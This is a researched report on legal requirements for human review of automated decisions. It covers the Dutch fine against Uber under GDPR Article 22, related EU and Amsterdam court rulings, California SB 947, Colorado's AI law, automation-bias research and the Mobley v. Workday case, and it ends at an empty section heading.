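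## Uber drivers and the European limits on fully automated decisions

Article 22 of the European Union's General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR) generally prohibits private companies and most public bodies from letting software alone make a decision that seriously affects someone. It has applied since 2018 and is much broader than the WISeR pilot's rule that a clinician must review every refusal, which applies to six companies. In August 2026 the Dutch data protection authority fined Uber €824,990,000 for breaking Article 22 and for telling drivers too little about its automated decisions.

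### From a French complaint to a Dutch fine

The case began in 2020, when the Ligue des droits de l'Homme, a human rights group, complained to the French data protection regulator, CNIL, on behalf of more than 170 Uber drivers. According to CNIL's *Automated decisions* (2026), the complaint covered what Uber told drivers about their data, where it sent the data, and how it disconnected drivers from the platform. The Dutch regulator led the investigation because Uber's European headquarters is in Amsterdam.

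The authority dealt with the complaint in parts. It first fined Uber €10 million, partly because the company had not said how long it kept drivers' data, as Fortune (2024) reports. In July 2024 it fined the company another €290 million for sending drivers' data to the United States without adequate protection. It ruled on the disconnections last, more than six years after the earliest incidents.

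The European Data Protection Board's *Dutch DPA fines Uber EUR 824 990 000 for unlawful automated decision-making* describes three kinds of automatic decision between 2018 and 2022:

- temporary suspension of a driver suspected of fraud
- temporary suspension of a driver with low customer ratings
- permanent removal of a driver whose ratings stayed low

The regulators found no human involvement in any of the three kinds of decision. When a driver's rating fell too low or the software flagged suspected fraud, Uber closed the account, and the driver earned nothing from Uber until it reopened. Suspected fraud included taking unnecessary detours to raise the fare and accepting trips without meaning to complete them.

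The authority also found that Uber had not told drivers enough about these decisions. A company that collects someone's data must tell them about any fully automated decisions covered by Article 22, including broadly how the decisions work and how they could affect that person. A suspended driver who didn't know the decision was automated might assume that somebody at Uber had studied his record and disbelieved him. PPC Land, a trade publication, cites a survey by the authority in which nearly two in five Dutch residents did not know they could demand human intervention in an automated decision.

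Uber has appealed, and told the Associated Press that the authority had examined "historic policies that were discontinued years ago", according to ABC News' *Uber fined nearly $1B by Dutch regulators over automated suspensions of accounts* (2026). The authority agrees that the violations have ended. Uber also says that fraud suspensions were usually brief, and that a person always reviewed the case before the company permanently removed a driver for fraud.

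The two sides disagree about permanent removals for low ratings. Uber denies that it ever automated them, according to Sterling's *Exclusive-Dutch regulator fines Uber $966 million for automating driver suspensions*. But DutchNews' *Dutch privacy watchdog fines Uber €825m over drivers’ rights* (2026) paraphrases the company as saying that it no longer does this, which would imply that it once did. Uber's internal records should show whether anyone reviewed those drivers' files before removing them.

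Uber calls the fine disproportionate, partly because it removed only 126 drivers in Europe for low ratings in 2021. That small number weakens any argument that human review was impractical. Spending an hour on each case, at €50 an hour for staff, would have cost €6,300 that year. Temporary suspensions may have been far more common, but the authority has not published their number.

### What Article 22 prohibits

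Article 22 is worded as a person's right not to be subject to certain decisions, but in practice it works as a prohibition, which a company can break even if nobody objects. Biber (2024), in *Between Humans and Machines*, traces this reading to European regulators' guidelines and to an adviser to the EU's Court of Justice. The court adopted it in December 2023. Uber could therefore breach Article 22 even if its drivers had not asked for a human reviewer.

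The prohibition applies to a decision "based solely on automated processing". Under the guidelines, "solely" means without meaningful human involvement. A reviewer's involvement is meaningful only if she has the authority and competence to change the result, so Article 22 still covers a decision when a person merely passes on the software's output.

The decision must also have a legal or similarly significant effect on the person. Ending a driver's contract has a legal effect. A suspension may leave the contract in place, but it takes away the driver's income. Smaller decisions can qualify if their combined effect is significant. The Amsterdam Court of Appeal treated Uber's pricing system as significant because it sets the fare for every trip, even though a single fare makes little difference to a driver.

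There are three exceptions. Software may decide alone if:

- this is necessary for a contract with the person
- EU or national law authorises it
- the person has given explicit consent

Uber would have had trouble relying on any of these exceptions. It could easily have had a person check the 126 removals, so it could hardly argue that automation was necessary. Consent must be freely given, which is doubtful if a driver who refuses loses his work. Further limits apply to sensitive data, such as health or ethnic origin.

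Even where the contract or consent exception applies, the person must at least be able to give their side, contest the decision and have a human intervene. A law that authorises automated decisions must contain suitable safeguards.

A company has a reasonable argument for suspending a driver automatically if the account has been stolen, because waiting a day for a reviewer could put passengers at risk. It could try to justify an immediate suspension under the contract exception, provided it told the driver why and had a person hear the driver's side quickly. The argument for automatic suspension is much weaker when a driver's ratings have fallen gradually over several months.

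### The reviewers in Kraków

The French complaint concerned decisions that no human had reviewed. A separate group of drivers, from Britain and Portugal, went to court over the harder question of whether Uber's reviewers did enough to keep its decisions from counting as fully automated.

Uber permanently closed four drivers' accounts for alleged fraud. Its software used dozens of rules to flag suspicious behaviour, and two risk-team employees then had to agree before Uber removed a driver, according to WageIndicator's *March 2021* and BDK Advokati's *Uber judgment*. In 2021 an Amsterdam court accepted this as human involvement. On 4 April 2023 the Court of Appeal disagreed for three of the four drivers, finding that Uber had not shown the review to be "much more than a purely symbolic act".

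The appeal judges relied on several gaps in Uber's evidence. TaxiPoint's *Uber and Ola Cabs lose fresh data rights ruling* reports that the team worked in Kraków, Poland, and that Uber had not made clear what its members knew or what qualifications they had. Nobody had spoken to the three drivers, and the messages closing their accounts did not describe what they had supposedly done. Uber's privacy statement also said that it used automated decisions to deactivate users for fraud.

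Uber did interview the fourth driver before closing the account. The court accepted this as enough evidence of real human involvement, so the driver lost the claim.

An interview with the driver is an imperfect test of whether an employee used their own judgment. One employee could listen to the driver and still do whatever the software recommended, while another could study his trips for an hour without calling him and conclude that the software was wrong. But an interview lets the driver mention something missing from the data. If the software flagged a detour, he can explain that the police had closed the road.

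According to WageIndicator's *April 2023*, the court also had no examples or figures for cases in which the risk team contacted a driver after a first warning and then decided whether to remove him. Such evidence would come closer to the removal test described at the start of this report. If the team had regularly cleared drivers whom the software flagged, Uber could have used the figures to show that its reviewers affected the outcome. Requiring two employees to agree doesn't show this, especially if both saw the same flag and records.

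The Court of Appeal decided two related cases on the same day, one brought by six Uber drivers and the other by three drivers for its competitor Ola. The drivers wanted to know how the companies set prices, assigned rides and calculated fraud scores. Both companies argued that explaining this would expose trade secrets and help fraudsters. Fountain Court Chambers (2023), one of whose barristers advised the drivers' lawyer, notes that the judges found withholding the information disproportionate, given how badly unexplained dismissals affect drivers. The companies had to disclose the factors they used and the rough weight of each.

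The drivers did not get an explanation immediately after winning. ADCU, the union that supported them, describes a further ruling in October 2023 concerning two of the drivers in *Uber ordered to pay €584,000 in penalties for failure to comply*. Uber had sent the two more information about its human review, which the appeal judges had already dismissed as symbolic, but nothing about how the software had profiled them. By then Uber owed them €584,000 in penalties, and the amount was growing by €4,000 a day.

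### SCHUFA and scores that decide for others

Uber ran both the software and the review, but in lending, one company often calculates the score and another makes the decision. If a bank refuses someone a loan because of a credit agency's score, the agency can say that it only supplied a number, and the bank can say that its loan officer made the decision. If both arguments were accepted, Article 22 would not protect the applicant.

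The Court of Justice dealt with this in December 2023 in *SCHUFA Holding (Scoring)*. SCHUFA is a private German credit agency that rates how likely people are to pay their debts. A loan applicant who had been refused by a bank asked SCHUFA how it had calculated the score. SCHUFA outlined its method but kept the details secret.

The court ruled that calculating the score is itself an automated decision if the lender "draws strongly" on it. In Germany, according to the court that referred the case, a poor score led banks to refuse a loan almost every time. The Advocate General, who advised the court on its ruling, had argued that in such cases the applicant is affected as soon as the agency produces the score, because the bank merely applies it.

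If a bank's officers lend to only 4 of 200 applicants with poor scores, the score determined the result for 98 per cent of them, so the agency has very probably made the decision. If the officers lend to 80, they seem to be using considerable judgment of their own. The court set no percentage, so national courts must decide the cases in between.

This approach makes nominal review less useful as a defence, because courts have to consider what happens to applicants as well as who signs. It also puts the duty to explain on the agency, which knows how it produced the score. But the ruling was about one company relying on another's score, so a court would have to extend the reasoning to cover a company that scores people itself and has its own staff approve the results. The Amsterdam judges, however, had already reached a similar conclusion about Uber through different reasoning.

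### What an explanation has to contain

An Austrian mobile phone company refused a customer a €10-a-month contract because an automated check by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet Austria had found the customer's finances too weak. The customer asked the agency how it had reached that result. The case went to the Court of Justice, which ruled in *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* in February 2025.

The customer was entitled to know the procedure and principles that the agency had actually applied to the customer's data to reach the result. A complex formula would not be enough, because most people couldn't use it. The explanation has to be concise and easy to understand. The court suggested that an agency might meet this requirement by showing how far a change in the customer's data would have led to a different result.

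A company that wants to protect a trade secret must give the disputed information to the regulator or a court, which then weighs the company's interests against the customer's. Eric Loomis could not get this kind of review when he challenged his COMPAS score in Wisconsin.

### A counterfactual explanation in numbers

The court's suggestion resembles a method that Wachter, Mittelstadt and Russell proposed in *Counterfactual Explanations without Opening the Black Box* (2018). They wanted to tell people what would have changed a decision without making them understand the whole model. The method searches for the facts *x*′ that minimise

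*λ* × (*f*(*x*′) − *y*′)² + *d*(*x*, *x*′)

where *x* is the applicant's actual data, *f* is the model, *y*′ is the result she wanted and *d* is the distance between her actual data and the imagined data. The first part penalises answers that miss the result she wanted, and *λ* is raised until the search gets close enough to it. The second part favours small changes. To compare a change in income with a change in something else, Wachter and colleagues divide each change by how much that factor typically varies between people.

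Suppose the courier from the first section applies to a European bank that uses this formula:

score = 380 + 2 × (income in thousands of euros) − 40 × (number of defaults)

The bank lends to anyone who scores 408 or more. She earns €30,000 and her file shows one default, so she scores 380 + 60 − 40 = 400, and the bank refuses her. Two changes would each have reversed the decision:

| Change | New score | Typical variation | Distance |
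| --- | --- | --- | --- |
| €4,000 more income | 408 | €8,000 | 0.5 |
| One default fewer | 440 | 1 default | 1.0 |

The smallest change is the extra income, so the bank tells her she would have got the loan if she had earned €34,000. This describes the model correctly, but the default in her file is again her namesake's. The explanation does not show that with the right data she would have scored 440 and got the loan on her present income.

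The bank chooses the comparison group, so it has some control over whether she learns about the default. If it compared her only with other couriers, whose incomes typically vary by €3,000, the distance for income would be 1.33. The default would then be the smaller change, and she would immediately see that something was wrong.

Wachter and colleagues recommend giving people several counterfactuals, and two would have been enough here. She could also use her separate GDPR rights to get a copy of her data and have it corrected. None of this would help if the data were accurate and she objected to the rule itself, for example because the default was hers but happened while she was in hospital. Every counterfactual takes the 40-point deduction as given, so none can show whether the bank should have made an exception.

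A suspended driver could have the same problem. If he were told, "Your account would have stayed open if your route had been two kilometres shorter," he would learn what the software reacted to, but not whether anyone had considered that the shorter road was closed.

### New rules for platforms and high-risk AI

Article 22 was written for automated decisions of every kind. The Platform Work Directive, which the EU adopted in 2024, is about companies such as Uber that organise work through an app, and it protects self-employed drivers as well as employees. Member states had until 2 December 2026 to put it into national law. Under the directive:

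- a human being must take any decision to restrict, suspend or close a worker's account
- the platform must give written reasons by the day the decision takes effect
- the worker can discuss the decision with a contact person and ask for a review, and the platform must answer in writing within two weeks
- if the decision infringed the worker's rights, the platform must correct it promptly or, if it can't, pay compensation
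- the people who oversee the system must have the training and authority to override it, and the platform may not punish them for doing so

The duties to give reasons and review the decision also apply when software only supported a human decision. A driver therefore doesn't have to prove that the human review was nominal to get an explanation. But a directive generally binds a private company only through national law, so a driver in a country that has missed the deadline can't simply enforce these rules against Uber.

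The EU's AI Act adds duties for AI systems it classes as high-risk, including many used to manage workers or assess people's credit. Vendors must design these systems so that a person can understand their limits, watch for automation bias and disregard or reverse the output. Deployers must assign oversight to people with the necessary competence, training and authority. Someone seriously affected by a decision based on the system's output can ask the deployer to explain the part the system played and the main elements of the decision. As under the directive, this right applies even if a person made the final decision.

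Most of these duties were due to begin in August 2026. An amendment that took effect on 27 July postponed the high-risk rules to 2 December 2027 for uses such as employment and credit, and to 2 August 2028 for AI built into certain regulated products. The right to an explanation depends on the high-risk classification, so it will probably have little effect before those dates. The Act's definition of AI also leaves out software that only follows rules written by people, so the right might not cover a fraud detector like Uber's.

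| | Does a real human reviewer remove the right? | What the affected person can get |
| --- | --- | --- |
| GDPR, Article 22 | Yes | Human intervention, a chance to respond and a way to contest the decision |
| GDPR, right to an explanation | Yes, according to the Amsterdam Court of Appeal | The reasons for the automated decision |
| Platform Work Directive | No | Written reasons, a review within two weeks, and correction or compensation |
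| AI Act, right to an explanation | No | The system's role and the main elements of the decision |

In November 2025 the European Commission also proposed changing Article 22, replacing the individual right with a list of conditions under which software may decide alone. A company could then rely on the contract exception even if a person could have made the same decision. The proposal had not become law by 22 August 2026, when PPC Land described the provision as still "in flux". The postponement of the AI Act's duties came from the same package of reforms but passed separately. If the change to Article 22 passes as proposed, a platform could more easily argue that it needs automatic removals to run its contracts with drivers, although it would still have to provide the safeguards.

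### Does the rule encourage nominal review?

As with the courier's loan, a company could try to avoid Article 22 by paying someone to click "confirm". If a court accepts the click as human involvement, the driver may also lose his right to an explanation, which would leave him worse off than if the company had openly let the software decide alone.

In *Leg het me nog één keer uit*, Metikoš (2023) criticizes the Amsterdam judges for limiting the right to an explanation to fully automated decisions, because people also need one when an algorithm plays a crucial part in a decision that a person formally makes. Austria's data protection authority had taken the broader view in 2020, when it granted a request for an explanation of a decision that was not fully automated.

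The courts have made nominal review riskier, since they look at what the reviewer did. But a driver can't tell what the reviewer did, because he gets the same message whether an employee in Kraków spent an hour or two seconds on his file. The three successful drivers had lost their accounts between 2018 and 2020, and they lost in one court before a judge in another ruled for them and called the review symbolic.

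A large fine could make real reviews worth paying for even if few drivers sue. Suppose a platform suspends 10,000 drivers a year, and a real review costs €25 while a nominal one, in which an employee just clicks to approve, costs €1. Nominal review saves the platform €240,000 a year. But if it carried even a 1 per cent annual risk of an €825 million fine, the expected cost would be €8.25 million a year, so the platform should pay for real reviews. The Uber decision doesn't establish such a risk, because the authority found no human involvement at all. The authority hasn't yet shown that it would fine a company as heavily when human reviewers are involved but almost never disagree with the software.

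In draft guidance from March 2025, the authority argued that reviewers must have real power to overrule an algorithm and must use it when necessary. The new directive goes further by protecting reviewers who disagree with the algorithm. It also requires a human to take the decision. The review could still be nominal, but the driver would keep his right to be given reasons and to have the decision reviewed again.

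### What a late fine does for a driver

Suppose a driver who earned €700 a week from Uber lost his account for two weeks in 2019. He would have lost €1,400 and might have missed his rent or a car payment. Seven years later, the authority fined Uber about 1.85 per cent of its 2025 turnover. If the fine survives the appeal, the money will go to the Dutch state, not to the driver.

A driver can claim compensation separately under the GDPR. PersonalData.io, a Swiss group that helped the French drivers obtain their data, is preparing a class action. Uber could argue that the missing review didn't cause some drivers' losses because a careful reviewer would have suspended them anyway. Evidence about an individual driver's detour in 2019 may be hard to find by now.

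The fine may also be reduced or annulled. PPC Land cites a May 2026 analysis that found nearly 40 per cent of the €7.1 billion in GDPR fines announced so far had been annulled or was under legal challenge. Uber is still contesting the two earlier fines that came from the same complaint.

Still, the practice ended by 2022, before the authority had imposed any of the three. The drivers had complained in 2020, and the Amsterdam lawsuit was already under way, so Uber may have changed its system because it expected trouble. It could also have had commercial reasons, and no published evidence settles the matter. If the complaint did cause the change, it protected later drivers too, because Uber changed the method for everyone. Robodebt's victims couldn't protect others in this way by winning their individual appeals.

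For a driver who has just lost his account, the directive's two-week deadline probably matters more than the size of the fine. A prompt review could have put the driver in the example back to work before he lost much more than the €1,400. Uber's current policy also lets drivers appeal, but the company has not published how often appeals succeed.

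## American laws that require a human reviewer in employment decisions

On 30 September 2026, California's governor, Gavin Newsom, signed Senate Bill 947 (SB 947), which bars employers from relying solely on software to decide whether to discipline or dismiss someone. It takes effect on 1 July 2027. Tobey, Carr and Atleson write in *California Leads the Way With New Slate of AI Bills* (2026) that no other American state has such a ban. Article 22 of Europe's GDPR has a similar rule for serious decisions of every kind, but SB 947 adds duties that apply even when a person took part in the decision.

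The Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection's *SB 947 (McNerney)* (2026) gives an example of what worried lawmakers. A company put AI cameras in its delivery vans to score its drivers on safety. The system marked drivers down when other cars cut in front of them, and some drivers wrongly lost bonuses. A Californian company might use similar scores to decide which drivers to dismiss.

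### What the reviewer has to do

SB 947 has separate rules for relying "solely" and "primarily" on an automated system, but the enacted text, reproduced in GovBuddy's *SB 947* (2026), defines neither word. The company may not rely solely on the score, but it may rely primarily on the score if a human corroborates the decision and the driver gets a written notice. If the score was only a minor consideration, the law requires neither the corroboration nor the notice.

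A company that relies solely on the score is presumably also relying primarily on it, so the law's effect depends mostly on the duty to corroborate. Primary reliance is harder to distinguish from lesser reliance. A manager might say that she dismissed the driver because of his attitude and that the score only confirmed her opinion. One test would be whether she would have dismissed him without the score, but the Labor Commissioner and the courts will have to decide what "primarily" means.

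The reviewer can corroborate the decision with the data behind the score or with other relevant information. The law suggests managers' evaluations, personnel files, the employee's work, peer reviews and witness interviews, but doesn't require any of them. If she can't corroborate the output, or finds it inaccurate, incomplete or misleading, the company may not use it to discipline or dismiss the driver.

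The first option is weak because SB 947 doesn't say which of the system's data the reviewer must check. Suppose the camera logged 14 cases of driving too close to the vehicle in front. If the reviewer just counts the 14 entries in the log, she has arguably corroborated the score with the data that produced it, but she hasn't learned why the van was too close. If she watches the video, which the system also collected, she can see the other cars cutting in.

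### What the dismissed worker gets

The notice must be a separate document in plain language, and the company must send it when it tells the driver of the decision. It must state that:

- the company relied primarily on an automated system
- a human reviewed the decision and corroborated the output
- the driver can contact a named or otherwise identified person for more information, and can ask for a description of his own data that the system used
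- the company may not retaliate against him for using these rights

The driver therefore gets notice and some of the reasons, but the employer doesn't have to tell him his score or what the reviewer found. SB 947 also doesn't entitle him to respond before the decision or to have someone decide it again afterwards. The only required review takes place before he hears about the decision, so he may never get to tell the reviewer about the cars that cut in.

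SB 947 does not let a driver sue for a violation. The Labor Commissioner can investigate, issue a citation or go to court, and public prosecutors can also enforce the law. Once they show that the company used a system to make the decision, the company has to prove either that it did not rely primarily on the system or that it followed the rules. This helps enforcement because the company holds the records. But someone first has to find out that the company used a system, and the driver gets no notice if the company decides that it did not rely primarily on one.

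The civil penalty is $500 per violation. If a reviewer costs $45 an hour, twenty minutes with the video costs $15 and one minute with the log costs 75 cents, so the quick check saves $14.25, or 2.85 per cent of the penalty. The quick check is therefore cheaper for the company if the state penalises fewer than about 3 in 100 nominal reviews. A court could also order punitive damages and legal costs, which would considerably increase what the company pays, but only in cases that the state chooses to bring.

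### How the bill got narrower

Newsom had vetoed a broader bill, SB 7, in October 2025. It would have required employers to tell workers and job applicants about automated systems before using them, and would have restricted the use of customer ratings. An early version would also have barred employers from relying primarily on a system for discipline and dismissal, according to the Assembly Committee on Privacy and Consumer Protection. A later version allowed this with human review. Fisher Phillips' *California Set to Restrict AI Use in the Workplace* noted that SB 7 didn't clearly distinguish relying "solely" on a system from relying "primarily" on it, and SB 947 has the same gap.

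In his veto message, Newsom agreed that unregulated systems could harm workers. But he objected to requiring notices about "even the most innocuous tools" and thought customer ratings could help employers reward good workers. SB 947 dropped the advance notices and the limits on ratings.

Lawmakers then weakened California's SB 947 further in its last amendment, which LegiScan's *CA SB947* (2026) dates to 21 August. CalMatters' *SB 947* (2026) shows the changes.

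| | Before the last amendment | As enacted |
| --- | --- | --- |
| Who is protected | Employees and independent contractors | Employees |
| Reviewer's task | Carry out an independent investigation | Corroborate the decision |
| What the worker can request | A copy of 12 months of data, the system's output and the supporting evidence | A description of the data used |
| Predicting workers' behaviour | Banned as a basis for employment decisions | Banned if used to punish workers for exercising legal rights |
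| Labor Commissioner | Must enforce the law | May enforce the law |
| Burden of proof | No special rule | On the employer once the use of a system is shown |

Removing contractors from the bill matters most for app-based work. The earlier text also covered "deactivation", which Capitol Weekly's *Shaping AI's Effect on Employment in California* describes as closing the accounts of workers such as rideshare and delivery drivers. Uber and Lyft were among the bill's registered opponents. Under the final text, an app company that classifies its drivers as contractors can argue that none of these rules apply, whereas Europe's Platform Work Directive protects self-employed drivers.

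Supporters cited a 2025 survey by ResumeBuilder, a website for job seekers, in which 60 per cent of managers said they used AI for decisions about workers, such as raises and dismissals. A fifth of those managers, or about 12 per cent of all those surveyed, let it make final decisions without human input. A website's poll is weak evidence of how common this practice is, but it suggests that the practice the ban targets does occur.

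Xinhua's *California governor signs laws to protect workers from AI risks* (2026) reports that the California Chamber of Commerce opposed SB 947 because of compliance costs and possible penalties. The chamber's coalition also argued that the bill could discourage development of tools that reduce bias. The Business Software Alliance (2026), whose members include OpenAI, Microsoft and Workday, complained that employers would face several sets of rules with different definitions and had no guidance on when reliance on AI counts as primary.

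The Alliance preferred rules that California's privacy agency had already adopted, which businesses must follow from 1 January 2027. These define human involvement much better than SB 947 does. The reviewer must know how to interpret the output, analyse it with other relevant information, and have authority to change the decision. If no reviewer meets these requirements, the person affected can generally opt out of the automated decision, unless the business instead lets them appeal to a human who considers what they have to say.

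However, these privacy rules stop applying if a qualified human is involved. The agency considered covering software whose output was a "key factor" in a human's decision, but chose not to. A dismissed driver could therefore have a right to appeal if nobody reviewed his score, but receive only SB 947's notice if somebody did. Lawmakers could fix this by keeping the agency's definition of a qualified reviewer but giving workers a right to appeal whether or not there was a review.

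### Colorado's second attempt

Colorado came closer to this combination. Its original AI Act, passed in 2024, covered "high-risk" systems used in areas such as employment. It required risk-management programmes, impact assessments and reasonable care, according to Davis Polk's *Colorado Repeals and Replaces Landmark AI Act* (2026). *Colorado Enacts Scaled-Back AI Law* (Scace, 2026) reports that the Act was due to take effect on 30 June 2026, but a federal court temporarily blocked its enforcement on 27 April.

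On 14 May Governor Jared Polis signed a replacement, Senate Bill 26-189, which drops all three of those requirements. It is due to take effect on 1 January 2027, though Davis Wright Tremaine's *Colorado AI Act Repealed and Replaced by Narrower Statute* (2026) notes that a lawsuit by the AI company xAI could delay it.

Colorado's new law applies when automated technology "materially influences" a decision about something important, such as a job. The old law applied if the technology's output helped someone decide and could have changed the result. Now the output must actually affect the result, according to ZwillGen. Unlike California's privacy rules, the Colorado law has no automatic exemption for decisions that a human reviews. But if a reviewer independently examines every case, the employer might argue that the system had no material influence.

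The law also excludes software that only summarises or organises information for a person, without producing a score, recommendation or other inference that materially influences the decision. This distinction could be difficult to apply to language models. If a model's summary of a driver's file leaves out the supervisor's note about other cars cutting in, the omission may harm the driver as much as a low score would.

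In Colorado, a rejected applicant or dismissed employee can see and correct the personal data used, and in some situations get "meaningful human review", according to the Colorado Department of Law (2026). Mondaq's *Colorado Replaces Landmark AI Act* adds that employers must offer review only as far as is commercially reasonable. A company with 50,000 applicants for 200 jobs will probably say that it can't review every rejection. The article also says that only the state attorney general can enforce the law, and that a business gets 60 days to correct a violation. *Colorado Legislature Again Amends Landmark AI Law*, by the privacy group EPIC, criticises this, along with the law's exemptions for many industries likely to use the technology.

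The strength of the right to review depends on rules that Colorado's attorney general proposed on 11 August 2026. The draft stresses that the review must be independent and that the reviewer must have authority to override the result, according to Ogletree Deakins (2026). It also covers reviewers' qualifications and the records employers must keep. Regulators asked the public to choose between two tests for whether the law covers a tool. Fisher Phillips warns in *Colorado Releases Proposed Rulebook for AI-Assisted Hiring and Employment Decisions* (2026) that this choice will decide whether some of the most common recruiting tools are covered. A revised draft followed on 6 October, and public comments closed on 26 October.

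In one of those comments, Kerry Thornhill, a master's student, argues that naming a category of data, such as "employment information", isn't enough. An applicant who learns that the system counted four months of relevant experience against a requirement of twelve can check the record or argue that other work should count. The comment, summarised in Contestability's *Making review rights usable*, also asks for records, made during the review, of what the reviewer considered.

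### Can people do the checking?

All these laws depend on a person being able to recognise a bad recommendation. In *The Flaws of Policies Requiring Human Oversight of Government Algorithms* (2022), Ben Green surveyed 41 policies and compared what they required of people with research on how people use algorithms. Some of the policies restricted decisions made solely by software. Others emphasised that officials were free to disagree with it, or required their involvement to be meaningful. Green concluded that people generally can't do the checking that the policies require.

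He also thinks such policies can make things worse. Requiring human oversight reassures the public that a faulty system is safe, and it lets agencies and vendors avoid responsibility. The blame may then fall on the person who signed off on the decision, as it often does on lawyers who file AI-written documents.

Green's survey predates today's language models, but newer experiments support much of his criticism. In *No Thoughts Just AI* (Wilson, Sim and colleagues, 2025), 528 people chose between job candidates with comparable CVs for 16 occupations. They chose candidates from different racial groups at equal rates when they worked alone or with a simulated AI that had no racial preference. When the AI favoured one group, they favoured it too, in up to 90 per cent of cases. An employer that tested its recruiters only without the AI would have missed this bias.

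Expertise and training don't solve the problem either. *Automation Bias in Large Language Model Assisted Diagnostic Reasoning Among AI-Trained Physicians* (Qazi et al., 2025) reports a trial in which 44 doctors trained to use AI were given six written cases and advice from a language model. Doctors who got sound advice scored 84.9 per cent for diagnostic accuracy, while those who got advice with deliberate errors in three of the cases scored 73.3 per cent. The trial was small, and a good system would make errors in far fewer than half the cases. Rarer errors might be even harder to catch, though, because a doctor who has seen a hundred correct answers has less reason to look closely at the next one.

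People can also trust machines too little. The radiologists in Agarwal's experiment gave the software too little weight, and most judges in the mid-Atlantic city overrode their risk score when they should have followed it. People are bad at telling which recommendations to reject, so a law that simply encourages more overrides could increase mistakes.

### Designs that make checking easier or harder

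How employers arrange the review can affect how well people do it. In the hiring experiment, people who took a test of their unconscious associations between race and status before starting were 13 per cent more likely to pick candidates who didn't fit the stereotypes. This improvement was small compared with the AI's influence.

Some well-meant requirements backfire. In *Bias in the Loop* (2025), Beck, Eckman and colleagues had 2,784 people check AI suggestions in a labelling task. Those who had to correct every suggestion they marked as wrong were more likely to accept wrong suggestions, because agreeing took less work than disagreeing. An employer creates the same problem if a reviewer can confirm a dismissal with one click but has to write a page to stop it. Participants who were sceptical of AI caught more errors, so the employer's choice of reviewer also matters.

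*Fostering Appropriate Reliance on Large Language Models* (Kim, Vaughan and colleagues, 2025) reports a study of 308 people who answered questions with a language model's help. Adding an explanation made people rely more on the model's answers, whether they were right or wrong. People relied less on wrong answers when the model gave sources. A source gives the reader something outside the answer to check it against. The van's video gives the reviewer the same kind of check, which a fluent explanation of why the driver is dangerous does not provide.

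### What a real review would need

These findings suggest that for the company's reviewer to make a difference, she should see evidence that doesn't come from the score, including the video and the driver's own account. Ideally she would write down her opinion before seeing the score. That takes time, and if the company expects her to clear sixty files an hour, she will have to trust the software whatever the law requires.

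The reviewer also needs authority to stop a dismissal and some protection when she does. If her manager treats each override as a delay, she will learn to agree with the score. SB 947 forbids retaliation against employees who use their rights or help enforce it, but doesn't clearly protect a reviewer who gets a poor evaluation for disagreeing with a score. The Platform Work Directive does protect such reviewers.

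The company should also record how often its reviewers disagree. To find out what a low override rate means, it could plant cases with known errors, as the bank could with its loan officer. Suppose its reviewers handle 1,000 real recommendations to dismiss someone, plus 50 planted ones that they should reject. They catch 10 of the 50, or 20 per cent. Among the real cases, they correctly reject 24. If real mistakes are about as hard to spot as the planted ones, those 24 are only a fifth of the total, so

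total mistakes ≈ 24 ÷ 0.20 = 120

About 96 people would then wrongly lose their jobs despite the review. If the reviewers had caught 40 of the 50 planted cases, the same 24 rejections would imply only 30 mistakes, of which the reviewers missed 6. The override rate is 2.4 per cent in both cases.

SB 947 requires none of this. California's civil rights rules require employers to keep data from automated systems for four years, so an investigator may be able to reconstruct how often reviewers disagreed with the systems, but not how many mistakes they missed.

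Green would ask for the evidence earlier. Under his alternative, which he calls institutional oversight, a government agency must first justify using an algorithm at all and show evidence that its proposed human oversight works. The public then reviews the justification, and the agency can't use the system until it has democratic approval. Under the same rule, the delivery company would have to test its reviewers with the planted cases before it dismissed anyone. If the reviewers caught only a fifth of them, the company would have to change the review or give up the system.

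This proposal puts the burden on the organisation that chose the software, which is also best placed to test it. But an agency can mislead whoever approves its plans, as officials did before Robodebt, and no advance test can anticipate everything that might be unusual about one driver, so a worker would still need a way to contest the decision. Private employers also don't normally need public approval for their software. A union contract is perhaps the nearest equivalent, and SB 947 lets unions waive its rules if their agreement protects workers from algorithmic management in other ways. Colorado has moved away from Green's approach by repealing its impact assessments, the part of its law that most resembled a justification in advance.

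### When the software vendor is answerable

SB 947 covers discipline and dismissal, so it doesn't help job applicants whom software rejects. They have relied mainly on discrimination law, and the leading case concerns the company that sold the software.

Derek Mobley, a Black man over 40 who has anxiety and depression, applied for more than 100 jobs through Workday, whose recruiting software many large employers use. Every employer turned him down. One rejection arrived at 1:50 a.m., less than an hour after he applied. In 2023 he sued Workday, alleging that its screening tools discriminated by race, age and disability. Workday denies this and says its customers control their hiring decisions.

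American discrimination law applies to employers and their agents. In July 2024 Judge Rita Lin ruled in *Mobley v. Workday* that Workday could be an agent if, as Mobley alleged, employers had delegated to its software their traditional job of rejecting or advancing applicants. She rejected his other theory, that Workday was an employment agency, and dismissed his claims of intentional discrimination. She let him proceed with his claim that the tools had a disparate impact, meaning that they disadvantaged a protected group whether or not anyone intended it.

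The ruling depends on what the software does in the hiring process. If a hospital tells a program to remove everyone without a nursing licence, the hospital has made the decision and the program carries it out. If the program ranks qualified nurses by how well they seem to fit and rejects the bottom half, the vendor has helped to choose who gets considered. The EU's Court of Justice reasoned in a similar way when it held SCHUFA responsible for scores that banks nearly always followed. The vendor's responsibility does not release the customer in either case, so the hospital can still be liable for its own hiring.

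A human reviewer often comes too late to help in these cases. If a recruiter interviews the 20 highest-ranked applicants out of 1,000, she may use excellent judgment about those 20 and never see the other 980. Those 980 can't tell from a single rejection that something was wrong, either. Suppose the software advances 20 per cent of applicants under 40 and 12 per cent of equally qualified older ones. Any older applicant it rejects might well have been rejected anyway, so someone would have to compare thousands of results to see the pattern.

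Whether applicants can sue together therefore matters. In May 2025, Judge Lin let the age claim proceed as a collective action. People aged 40 or over can opt in if they applied through Workday's platform since September 2020 and were denied a recommendation. Workday said in court papers that its software had rejected 1.1 billion applications in that period. In July 2025, the judge extended the case to applicants screened with HiredScore, an AI product Workday had bought. These preliminary rulings let Mobley's side notify other applicants, but did not decide whether the tools discriminated or whether Workday was in fact an agent.

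If vendors can be liable, they have a reason to test their products for disparate impact before selling them, which an employer with 40 vacancies a year could hardly do on its own. Vendors could try to make customers promise to cover any damages, but Colorado's new law limits this. Holland & Knight (2026) explains that the law voids contract terms that would compensate a party for its own discriminatory use of the technology. Neither a vendor nor an employer in Colorado would therefore be able to use a contract to avoid paying for its own discrimination.

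## Lawyers and AI-written filings: holding the signer responsible

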